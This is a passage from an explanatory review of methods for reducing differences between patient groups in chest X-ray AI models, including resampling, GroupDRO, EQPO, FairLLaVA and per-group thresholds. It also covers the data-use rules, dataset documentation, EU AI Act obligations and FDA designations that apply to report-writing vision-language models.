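| *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* | Balanced the races in the encoder's training images | Race gap in false positive rate about the same |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Repeated men's examples until they matched the number of women's | Gap in report scores remained |

Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of balancing the number of examples from men and women. Men already supplied 50,273 examples and women 51,965, so balancing added only about 3% more examples from men and could hardly have had much effect. The experiment therefore gives little support to their conclusion that balancing one factor isn't enough.

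*Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) provides a stronger test of sex balance. It trained classifiers on Stanford images of men only, women only or both. For the paper's own two encoders, the sex mix of the training images made no significant difference to results on male patients. Only one model was trained for each setting, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

*Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of an instruction corpus, in which report-writing models were trained on data skewed towards one sex. Standard scores barely changed, with one measure of similarity in meaning staying between 0.76 and 0.78. But a measure of word associations moved from -0.05 with balanced data to +0.79 and -0.94 with the two skewed sets. The mix of patients changed the models' language in a way that the standard scores didn't detect. Clinicians have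 not yet checked whether the changes include missed findings that matter to patients.

Horiuchi and colleagues changed only the stated race and sex in otherwise identical cases. This isolates the effect of the description, whereas studies of X-rays compare different people with different illnesses. However, the design can't measure what a model infers from the image itself. To test the effect of an instruction corpus, researchers would need to train several copies of a report-writing model on corpora that differ only in their mix of patients. They would then compare the copies' missed findings and false alarms on images that radiologists have read again.

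## Reducing differences between patient groups

A hospital can sometimes narrow a gap between patient groups by moving a classifier's decision threshold, but the builder of an instruction corpus has to act earlier. The easiest first step is to change the mix of patients, followed by reweighting the examples and then changing the training objective. Adjusting thresholds is the last resort and is hard to do with a model that answers in prose. Most of the evidence again comes from classifiers.

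### Adding, repeating and reweighting patients

Adding new patients from a small group helps more than repeating old examples, because it provides new examples of disease. It is also the most expensive remedy, because someone has to find, label and release the images. Active learning reduces the labelling by choosing the images the current model is least certain about. *From Detection to Mitigation* started with 15,000 labelled images and added 2,000 uncertain ones in each of ten rounds.

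If there are too few images of real patients from some groups, a builder can generate more. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models, a type of image generator, to add synthetic examples of underrepresented groups and conditions. The generator learns from existing images, so it probably can't produce a form of disease that those images don't show.

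Resampling repeats examples from small groups and drops some from large ones, so it needs no new images. In MIMIC-CXR, 61% of the images come from White patients and 3% from Asian patients. To give the four recorded categories equal shares, a builder would drop about three in five images of White patients and use each image of an Asian patient about eight times, which would also repeat any wrong labels.

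Reweighting keeps every image once and multiplies its loss by

$$w_g = \frac{1}{G \, s_g}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $s_g$ is the share of images from group $g$. The weight is about 0.4 for White patients and 8 for Asian patients. On average this has the same effect as resampling, but one image with a weight of 8 can change the model a lot in a single step, which may make training unstable.

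Neither method equalizes disease rates, so the model can still learn to give higher scores to the group with more disease. A builder could also balance sick and healthy patients within each group, but the model's estimates would then no longer match the real disease rates in either group.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of these remedies on chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR with six training methods and found that resampling reduced the gaps in some cases. Balancing only the encoder's pretraining images by race left the gaps in place, as described in the previous section.

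### Changing what training rewards

GroupDRO, another of the six methods, gives the most weight to the group that currently has the highest loss. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Yang, Zhang and colleagues could close this gap with GroupDRO, or with a method that removes demographic information, while keeping a similar AUROC.

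A builder can also include the accuracy gap between patient groups in the training loss. Accuracy is hard to train on directly because a tiny change in the model usually doesn't change whether an answer is right. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) replaces accuracy with a smooth approximation that training can improve gradually. Equal accuracy is still a weak goal, because one group's errors could be missed disease and the other's false alarms.

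Chen, Wang and colleagues changed the training of models that write or summarize reports. Their method needs no group labels at the selection step:

1. The model processes a batch of examples, and the program calculates the ordinary loss for each.
2. The model also scores several candidate reports of known quality. A second loss rises when it scores a worse candidate too close to, or above, a better one.
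3. The program adds the two losses and trains only on the examples with the highest totals.

The gaps fell by 35% on average across sex, age, race and several measures, while the quality of the text usually changed by less than 2%. However, an example can also be hard because its reference report is wrong. If a radiologist overlooked a clear effusion, a good model will have a high loss on that report, and the method will select it for extra attention. Builders should therefore correct the worst labels first.

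Reinforcement learning offers another place to intervene. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, had a model write several answers to each question and rewarded the correct ones. They then divided each answer's training signal by a factor that grows with the size of the patient group and with its average reward:

$$T = \sqrt{N} \times \bar{r}$$

Suppose one group has 10,000 examples and another has 100, with the same average reward. Ordinary training gives the smaller group about 1% of the signal, while this division gives it $10/(100+10)$, or about 9%.

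The table shows F1 in percentage points for two medical models, averaged over seven datasets. Only one of these datasets contains chest X-rays.

| Training | QoQ-Med3-8B, F1 | Largest gap | MedGemma-4B, F1 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.1 | 9.2 | 31.2 | 8.0 |
| With resampling | 27.7 | 8.7 | 28.4 | 8.4 |
| With GroupDRO | 27.6 | 9.6 | 32.7 | 8.7 |
| EQPO | 30.2 | 5.3 | 32.2 | 7.2 |
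| EQPO without demographic labels | 29.4 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 10.7 |

EQPO clearly helped the first model and made little difference to the second. The version without demographic labels groups questions by how well the model answers them. For MedGemma-4B, it gave the best F1 but also the widest gap between patient groups, so it can't replace demographic labels. If every answer to a question is wrong, they all get the same reward, so the training signal is zero and stays zero when EQPO divides it by a smaller number.

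Retraining only the last step of a classifier takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. *From Detection to Mitigation* kept the image encoder unchanged and replaced the final layer with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, which meant fitting about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. This reduced gaps between patient groups about as well as retraining the whole network with reweighting, adversarial training or extra altered images. Adding active learning reduced the gaps most, both at Stanford and in Boston.

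In one example, pleural effusion in women, the share of missed cases fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for White patients and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black patients, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian patients. The gap between the highest and lowest rates fell from 2.3 points to 1.0, partly because the lowest rate rose slightly. The thresholds were supposed to keep sensitivity above 95%, which is inconsistent with missing 14% to 16% of cases.

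### How FairLLaVA removes demographic information

Bhosale and colleagues designed FairLLaVA for models that write reports. They suspected that such models use signs of age, sex and race as shortcuts, so they trained a model to make those signs hard to recover from its internal state, the numbers that the language model computes between input and output.

For each batch of patients, training alternates between two steps:

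1. A small classifier tries to predict each patient's age group, sex and race from the internal state. Only the classifier changes in this step.
2. The classifier stays fixed while the report-writing model changes. The model's loss combines the usual next-token loss with a penalty for letting the classifier succeed.

The penalty for one attribute, such as sex, is

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i} \log \phi(a_i \mid h_j)$$

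$B$ is the number of patients in the batch, $a_i$ is patient $i$'s sex, $h_i$ is the internal state for that patient's X-ray, and $\phi$ is the probability the classifier gives. The first part is high when the classifier recognizes patients' sex from their own X-rays. The second part subtracts how probable the same answers would be given other patients' X-rays.

Take a batch of one woman and one man. The classifier gives "female" a probability of 0.9 for the woman and 0.2 for the man. The penalty is then

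$$\frac{\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8}{2} - \frac{\ln 0.2 + \ln 0.1}{2} \approx 1.79$$

If the classifier gives 0.5 for both patients, the penalty is zero. The model can achieve this by removing the information about patient group, but it may instead encode it in a way this classifier can't detect. Training a new classifier on the finished model would help to show which has happened.

The classifier adds little computation because it has only about 57,000 parameters. The model needs patients' demographic data only during training. Training the classifier alongside the model was important. When the researchers used an adversarial method with a classifier trained in advance, the reports became far worse.

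### When a smaller gap means a worse model

In symbols, the fairness gap for a measure $M$ is

$$\Delta M = \max_a M_a - \min_a M_a$$

A model can shrink this gap by doing worse for everyone, so Bhosale and colleagues also report an equity-scaled score, the overall score divided by one plus the gap:

$$\text{ES-}M = \frac{M_{\text{all}}}{1 + \Delta M}$$

This doesn't solve the problem completely. Suppose two models write reports for two equally large groups:

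| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Gap | Equity-scaled, in percent | Equity-scaled, as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 36 | 38 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.37 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20.0 | 0.20 |

Model A is much better for both groups, but Model B has the smaller gap between them. Model B also has the higher equity-scaled score when scores are in percent, but the ranking reverses when the same scores are written as fractions (0.38 instead of 38). Because the ranking depends on the choice of units, it is a poor basis for choosing a medical model.

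This happens in the published results too. Qwen2.5-7B writes poor reports, but its small race gap gives it an equity-scaled GREEN score for race of 5.6, compared with 3.1 for FairLLaVA. The researchers point out this problem themselves. The overall score and the worst group's score are easier to interpret.

### FairLLaVA's results

The tables below give the overall scores and raw gaps, starting with MIMIC-CXR. LLaVA-Rad has a very similar design but no fairness penalty.

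| Method | GREEN | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | RadGraph F1 | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 29.8 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 2.2 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial classifier | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
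| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 0.5 |

FairLLaVA lowered the overall GREEN score by about 1.5 points and narrowed most of the gaps between patient groups, a better tradeoff than reweighting. Resampling kept the overall GREEN score but nearly doubled the race gap. FairLLaVA also widened the race gap on GREEN, from 8.0 to 10.0. Among patients of the same age group and sex, however, the race gap narrowed from 6.3 to 4.8. Both changes are uncertain because the test included so few Hispanic patients.

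On PadChest, which has no record of race, the differences were small.

| Method | GREEN | Age gap | Sex gap | RadGraph F1 | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 39.8 | 31.5 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Resampling | 38.7 | 32.9 | 6.0 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Reweighting | 37.8 | 33.5 | 6.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| FairLLaVA | 40.0 | 30.5 | 4.6 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

FairLLaVA did best on nearly every measure here, but its penalty reduced an age gap of 31.5 points by only one point. Differences in disease rates and report length could account for part of that gap.

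The researchers also tried penalizing one attribute at a time. This usually improved the equity-scaled score for that attribute and often worsened it for the others.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

A model that treats groups equally at its training hospital may not do so elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their Boston classifiers on five other datasets combined. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher one elsewhere, but this pattern didn't always hold for fairness. For pleural effusion, the gaps between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gaps elsewhere. For pneumothorax and combinations of sex and race, the correlation was -0.50, so the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of finding and patient attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had only a weak positive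 one.

A change of hospital can affect patient groups by different amounts. One classifier trained at Stanford wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy at nearly the same rate there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points that could not have been predicted from the Stanford results.

Some builders must choose a model without being able to test it at other hospitals. Among models with a good AUROC, those whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gap in Boston. This supports methods like FairLLaVA's. The published p-value, about $10^{-94}$, is far too small for a comparison over 42 settings, so it is little help in judging how reliable the advantage is.

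In an MIT article, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, recommends that hospitals train models on their own patients if they have enough data. Few hospitals could do this for a large vision-language model, but many could test one on a few hundred of their own images from each patient group.

### Should a model ignore age and sex?

Removing demographic information makes sense if it serves only as a shortcut. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such information can also be a cause of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. They argue that in these cases a model should rely on it as much as its real effect justifies.

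Age is the hardest case in chest X-rays. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate of pleural effusion is 17.2% under the age of 60 and 29.8% above it. If an X-ray shows a faint sign that is three times as common in patients with an effusion, the probability of an effusion is 38% for a younger patient and 56% for an older one. A model that can't recognize age would estimate 48% for both if the two groups were equally large. With a 50% threshold, it would treat the groups alike by reporting no effusion in either, but it would miss more disease in the older group.

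The opposing argument is that these rates are specific to one hospital. A model that has learned them will overestimate disease in older people at a clinic where most of them are healthy. The reader of the report also usually knows the patient's age, so if the model uses it too, age may be counted twice.

FairLLaVA gave age the largest weight in its penalty because the gap between age groups was the largest. But age is also the attribute most likely to carry diagnostic information, and signs of it, such as calcium in the aorta, can belong in a report. FairLLaVA checked that the model still mentioned common findings at about the right rate in each group. The check covered only findings present in at least 70% of a group's reports (pleural effusion, pneumothorax and support devices), so it can't show whether the model stopped mentioning rarer findings that depend on age.

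There is less reason to keep race, because it is mostly a proxy for things that vary from place to place, such as living conditions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that deleting the race field isn't enough, since models can infer race from the image. A reasonable compromise is to penalize race, leave age in, and test the model separately on each age group. In FairLLaVA's comparison of patients matched for age and sex, penalizing race alone narrowed the race gap on GREEN as much as penalizing all three attributes.

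### Separate thresholds

A hospital can change a model's threshold without retraining it and reverse the change the same day. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* credits Hardt and colleagues with a method for choosing a threshold for each group so that error rates match. The paper recommends examining thresholds before retraining a model, but it does not test any method of adjusting them.

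The dispute is about what equal treatment means. In the previous section's bell-curve example, thresholds of 1 for group A and 1.5 for group B gave both groups the same sensitivity and false positive rate. Suppose that 20% of group A and 40% of group B have the disease. A score of 1.25 then means a 29% probability of disease in either group. With the separate thresholds, the model would classify a patient with this score as positive in group A but negative in group B. Patients in group B would need a 40% risk of disease to be classified as positive, compared with 20% in group A.

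A single threshold treats patients with equal risk the same way but gives the groups different error rates. When disease rates differ between groups, a hospital generally can't have both equal treatment at equal risk and equal error rates. Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw the same conflict in their "No Finding" classifiers, where models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. Separate thresholds are easier to defend when something unrelated to risk, such as a different X-ray machine, shifts the scores.

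Separate thresholds for each group also require the patient's race each time someone uses the model. Some patients won't have given it, and others belong to more than one group. Two patients with identical images and scores could get different answers because their recorded race differs. Each group needs enough sick patients to set its threshold. With 50 such patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

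Setting a separate threshold for each projection avoids most of these objections, because the machine usually records whether an image is anteroposterior or posteroanterior. Suppose that, in healthy patients, bedside (anteroposterior) images score 0.5 higher than standing (posteroanterior) ones, and a shared threshold gives false positive rates of 31% for bedside images and 16% for standing ones. If 70% of one group's images and 30% of another's are taken at the bedside, the groups' false positive rates will be 26% and 20%. Raising the bedside threshold by 0.5 lowers both to 16% without anyone needing to know the patient's race.

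Lotter used thresholds of this kind in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) and reduced a racial difference in underdiagnosis. These thresholds are worth trying first, but they will probably fix only part of the problem, since most of the 117 classifiers in the previous section still had a significant race gap within a single projection.

### What can replace a threshold in a model that writes

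A report-writing model assigns a probability to each possible next token rather than calculating a single score for pleural effusion. It can express the same finding as "small effusion", "fluid at the left base" or "blunted costophrenic angle", and the probability of each phrase depends on the words before it. Raising the probability of the word "effusion" would also make "no effusion" more likely.

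Several substitutes can recover something like a score:

- **Ask directly.** The user asks "Is there a pleural effusion?" and reads the probability of "Yes" instead of the written answer. This works only if the software reveals token probabilities, and the answer may contradict the model's own report.
- **Attach a classifier.** Ranjit and colleagues did this for CARE-X. A hospital could set thresholds on the classifier and have a radiologist look again when it disagrees with the report.
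- **Write several reports.** If a model mentions an effusion in 30% of its attempts at an image, one report will probably omit it. With ten reports and a rule that two mentions are enough, the chance of an alarm is 85%. For an image with a 2% chance of a mention per report, it is under 2%. The cost is ten times the computing.
- **Choose the examples in the prompt.** *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) adds eight solved cases to each question, four with the disease and four without, balanced across patient groups. This gave the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness among the methods tested on eye images for glaucoma. Eight extra chest X-rays may be more than some models can take.

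The first three let a hospital choose how readily the model raises an alarm, and vary this by projection if necessary. The fourth changes the answers less predictably, so the hospital would have to remeasure missed findings and false alarms after every change to the examples.

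## Permissions, documentation and release

Most of the radiology reports in these corpora come with legal conditions. MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, is available only through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data. Users must complete training in research ethics and sign an agreement before they can download the files. These conditions limit which language models a builder can use to edit the reports, and the terms of the other source datasets limit how much of the finished corpus the builder can publish.

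### What may be sent to a commercial model

The PhysioNet data use agreement forbids users from sharing access to the data and allows its use only for scientific research. PhysioNet explained in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) that these terms rule out sending reports to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. It suggested using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Gemini on Vertex AI, or Anthropic's Claude instead. Azure customers had to opt out of human review, in which Microsoft may look at customers' data to detect abuse.

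The current rules, dated 24 September 2025, are stricter. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) endorses no provider and strongly recommends running language models locally. Anyone who uses a cloud service must verify that it doesn't retain the data, train on them or let its staff review them. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertised as "zero data retention" may keep logs or temporary copies, and says researchers should not use a service if they can't fully verify how it handles data.

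These rules are somewhat confusing because PhysioNet still describes sending data through an API as prohibited but also sets conditions for doing so. Presumably a service that meets all the conditions doesn't count as a third party with access. But few researchers can inspect a cloud company's logs, so a local model is the only option that clearly complies.

For RadVLM, Deperrois and colleagues used GPT-4o on Azure with human review switched off, as the 2023 guidance suggested. They published the dataset on 25 September 2025, one day after the new rules appeared, so they must have processed the reports under the old ones. They don't mention whether Microsoft stored the reports, even briefly.

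The restrictions also apply to anything derived from MIMIC data. A researcher who downloads RadVLM's conversations can't simply paste them into a commercial chatbot to look for errors. The same problem arises when researchers use a commercial model to grade a trained model's answers against the radiologists' reports.

### Who may train on the generated text

A builder also needs permission to use the text that the language model returns. Large commercial providers, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, have generally prohibited customers from using output to develop competing models. The wording differs between providers and changes over time, so builders should save a copy of the terms in force when they generate the text.

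It is unclear how such a clause applies to a chest X-ray model. RadVLM cannot replace a general assistant like ChatGPT, but it answers questions in conversation, and AI companies increasingly sell their own medical products. A contract also normally binds only the customer who accepted it, so someone who downloads a published corpus may not be bound by the provider's terms unless the corpus's licence passes them on.

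*RadVLM model* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) tells users to follow the licences of the two open models behind RadVLM and the restrictions on each source dataset. It doesn't mention any terms for GPT-4o's output. A builder who plans a commercial release should get the provider's written permission or generate the text with an open model whose licence allows this use.

### What RadVLM's release lost

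Deperrois and colleagues left out the material from CheXpert (Stanford) and PadChest (Alicante) because of those datasets' terms. The remaining sources are all available on PhysioNet. The table counts repeated examples, as does the earlier comparison of hospitals.

| Place | Share of full corpus | Released examples | Share of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 57.8% | 641,408 | 89.1% |
| Stanford | 33.5% | 0 | 0% |
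| Hanoi | 7.1% | 78,267 | 10.9% |
| Alicante | 1.6% | 0 | 0% |

Boston accounts for 95% of the release when repetitions are removed. The excluded examples make up about 35% of the full corpus, though Deperrois and colleagues call them "not numerous". They include 43% of the report-writing pairs, 45% of the pairs for naming abnormalities and 82% of the phrases with boxes drawn by experts.

The exclusions also change the mix of patients. If the report-writing pairs resemble the datasets they came from, the number of pairs from Asian patients falls from about 25,000 to 7,000, and their share falls from 6% to 3%. The number from Black patients falls by about 9,000, but their share rises from 11% to 16%. Their share rises because Boston's dataset has a higher proportion of Black patients than Stanford's.

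A model trained on the release will probably do worse at other hospitals than one trained on the full corpus, because adding Stanford reports to Boston ones helped in the ReXrank comparison, mainly with wording. Deperrois and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data could make results differ from those of the official RadVLM model.

Users who get their own access to the Stanford and Alicante data can rebuild some of what is missing. The Stanford pairs for naming abnormalities are the easiest to rebuild, since a labeller and fixed rules produced the answers. The edited Stanford reports are harder because a language model has to edit them again. When builders can't publish such text, they could still publish the image identifiers, code and prompts. They could also ask the dataset's owner to host the edited reports under the original access terms.

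RadVLM is less restricted than its training data. Deperrois and colleagues released the model's weights on PhysioNet two weeks after the dataset's release, and those weights include whatever the model learned from the Stanford and Alicante data. Their spot checks found no word-for-word copies of training text, but they warn that language models can memorize fragments and say they can't rule this out.

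The licence for the weights is unclear. The model page lists both a Creative Commons licence, which allows noncommercial sharing of the files, and PhysioNet's restricted licence, which comes with an agreement that forbids sharing access. Following the stricter terms is safer until the builders clarify which apply.

### What documentation should let a reader check

The STANDING Together recommendations, an international consensus published in 2024, are the best-known standard for documenting health datasets. They call for dataset builders to describe which patient groups the data include, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, what is missing, and which biases they know of or suspect. They also call for dataset users to check how their models perform for different groups.

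An instruction corpus needs further documentation because software and language models have changed the data since it left the hospital. The table checks RadVLM's dataset page against a combined list of documentation items.

| What a reader needs to know | What the page gives | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and overlaps | Four source datasets, with counts for each task; Chest ImaGenome derived from MIMIC-CXR | Number of patients, and how many images appear in several tasks |
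| Patient groups | Nothing | Age, sex and race, and how often each is missing |
| Label rules | CheXbert labels; uncertain findings counted as absent | Treatment of findings the report doesn't mention |
| Generated text | GPT-4o as editor and writer; the kinds of information in the prompt | Exact model version, dates and settings |
| Human checks | A statement that experts have not assessed the generated text | An error rate, even from a small sample |
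| Images shared with test sets | Image paths, which users can compare with a test set | A list of the patients and images kept out of training |

The page states that the data had no expert review and gives the exact size of each task. But the abstract gives the size of the full corpus rather than the download, and the text doesn't mention that most examples come from one hospital. One citation for the excluded datasets leads to MS-CXR, which is in the release, and CheXpert, which was excluded, has no citation.

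Patient figures are the most serious omission for anyone studying bias. Users with access to the Boston hospital records could match many images to patients and count the groups, but it would be much more efficient for the builders to do this once and publish the totals.

Overlap with test sets is easy to miss when several datasets reuse the same X-rays. For example, a builder might keep an MS-CXR image out of the phrase-grounding training data but include the same image, under its MIMIC-CXR name, in the report-writing pairs. The model would then train on the report that contains the test phrase. Builders can prevent this by assigning each patient to training or testing before creating any pairs, and applying that assignment to every task.

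Documentation also has to identify the model version. RadVLM's model page gives a GREEN score of 27.7 for report writing and a score of 6.66 for ordinary conversations, whereas the paper gives 24.9 and 6.95. The released weights or the tests may have changed, but the page doesn't explain the difference.

Much of this information could go in the records themselves. A builder could add five fields to each pair:

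- **Source:** the dataset and hospital.
- **Patient:** the identifier already used in the source dataset, so that users can find overlaps.
- **Writer:** a radiologist, a labeller with a template, or a named version of a language model.
- **Original label:** for example, "uncertain", even if the answer treats the finding as absent.
- **Check:** whether a person compared the answer with the report, the image or neither.

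These fields would let users remove all the generated text, restore uncertain findings or train on data from one hospital at a time. The fields should have the same access controls as the source data.

### European rules on training data

The European Union's AI Act regulates the finished medical product, but its requirements also cover the corpus used to train it. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. They must also look for biases that could affect people's health and consider the geographical setting where the product will be used.

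AI medical devices fall under these rules if they need assessment by a notified body, an independent testing organisation, according to Arthur Cox's *Data and Digital*. Software that helps diagnose disease from X-rays would normally need this assessment. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the application of Article 10 to such devices. It will now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Taylor Wessing's *update ai enabled medical devices and ivds confirmed as high risk*.

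A product already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies often retrain models, so a product's obligations will often depend on whether retraining on a new corpus counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). RadVLM, as a research prototype, is probably exempt. A company that turned it into a medical product would have to document the training data, and the dataset page lacks the information it would need.

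Article 4a of the amended Act allows developers to process sensitive personal data, such as race and health records, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also have to restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. A developer relying on this exception therefore couldn't publish patients' race in a corpus or send it to a commercial model, but could publish totals for each group.

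The European Commission has until August 2027 to decide which of the AI Act's requirements it can relax where medical device law already provides equal protection. Developers have few technical standards to follow. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated guide, *AI Act* (2025).

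A separate reform of medical device law could change the rules again. The Parliament's health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the concern is relevant here because an exemption could remove the Act's specific requirements for training data.

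### American approvals and what companies disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked manufacturers to describe the sources of their training data, how well the data represent the intended patients, how the reference answers were produced, and how the device performs in different patient groups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer's full application normally isn't public.

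The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, 76% of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. By late June 2026, it had not authorised any of the new tools that draft radiology reports, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). However, some radiology practices were using them in studies approved by ethics boards.

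Three companies have announced Breakthrough Device Designations since March 2026. The designation gives a promising product closer contact with the FDA and faster review but doesn't authorize its sale.

| Product | Announced | What it drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | March 2026 | Chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc's software | June 2026 | Preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings |
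| Harrison.ai's software | November 2026 | Radiology reports |

Cognita's product is reportedly the first generative radiology model to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). Reuter (2026) reports a second designation in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, and Harrison.ai announced a third in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026). No report-writing model seems to have received full FDA authorisation by early December 2026.

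The FDA has cleared a related product, Chest XRay, that detects and locates abnormalities. It is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes the training data only as a large volume of chest X-ray images, without identifying the hospitals or patient groups or explaining where the labels came from.
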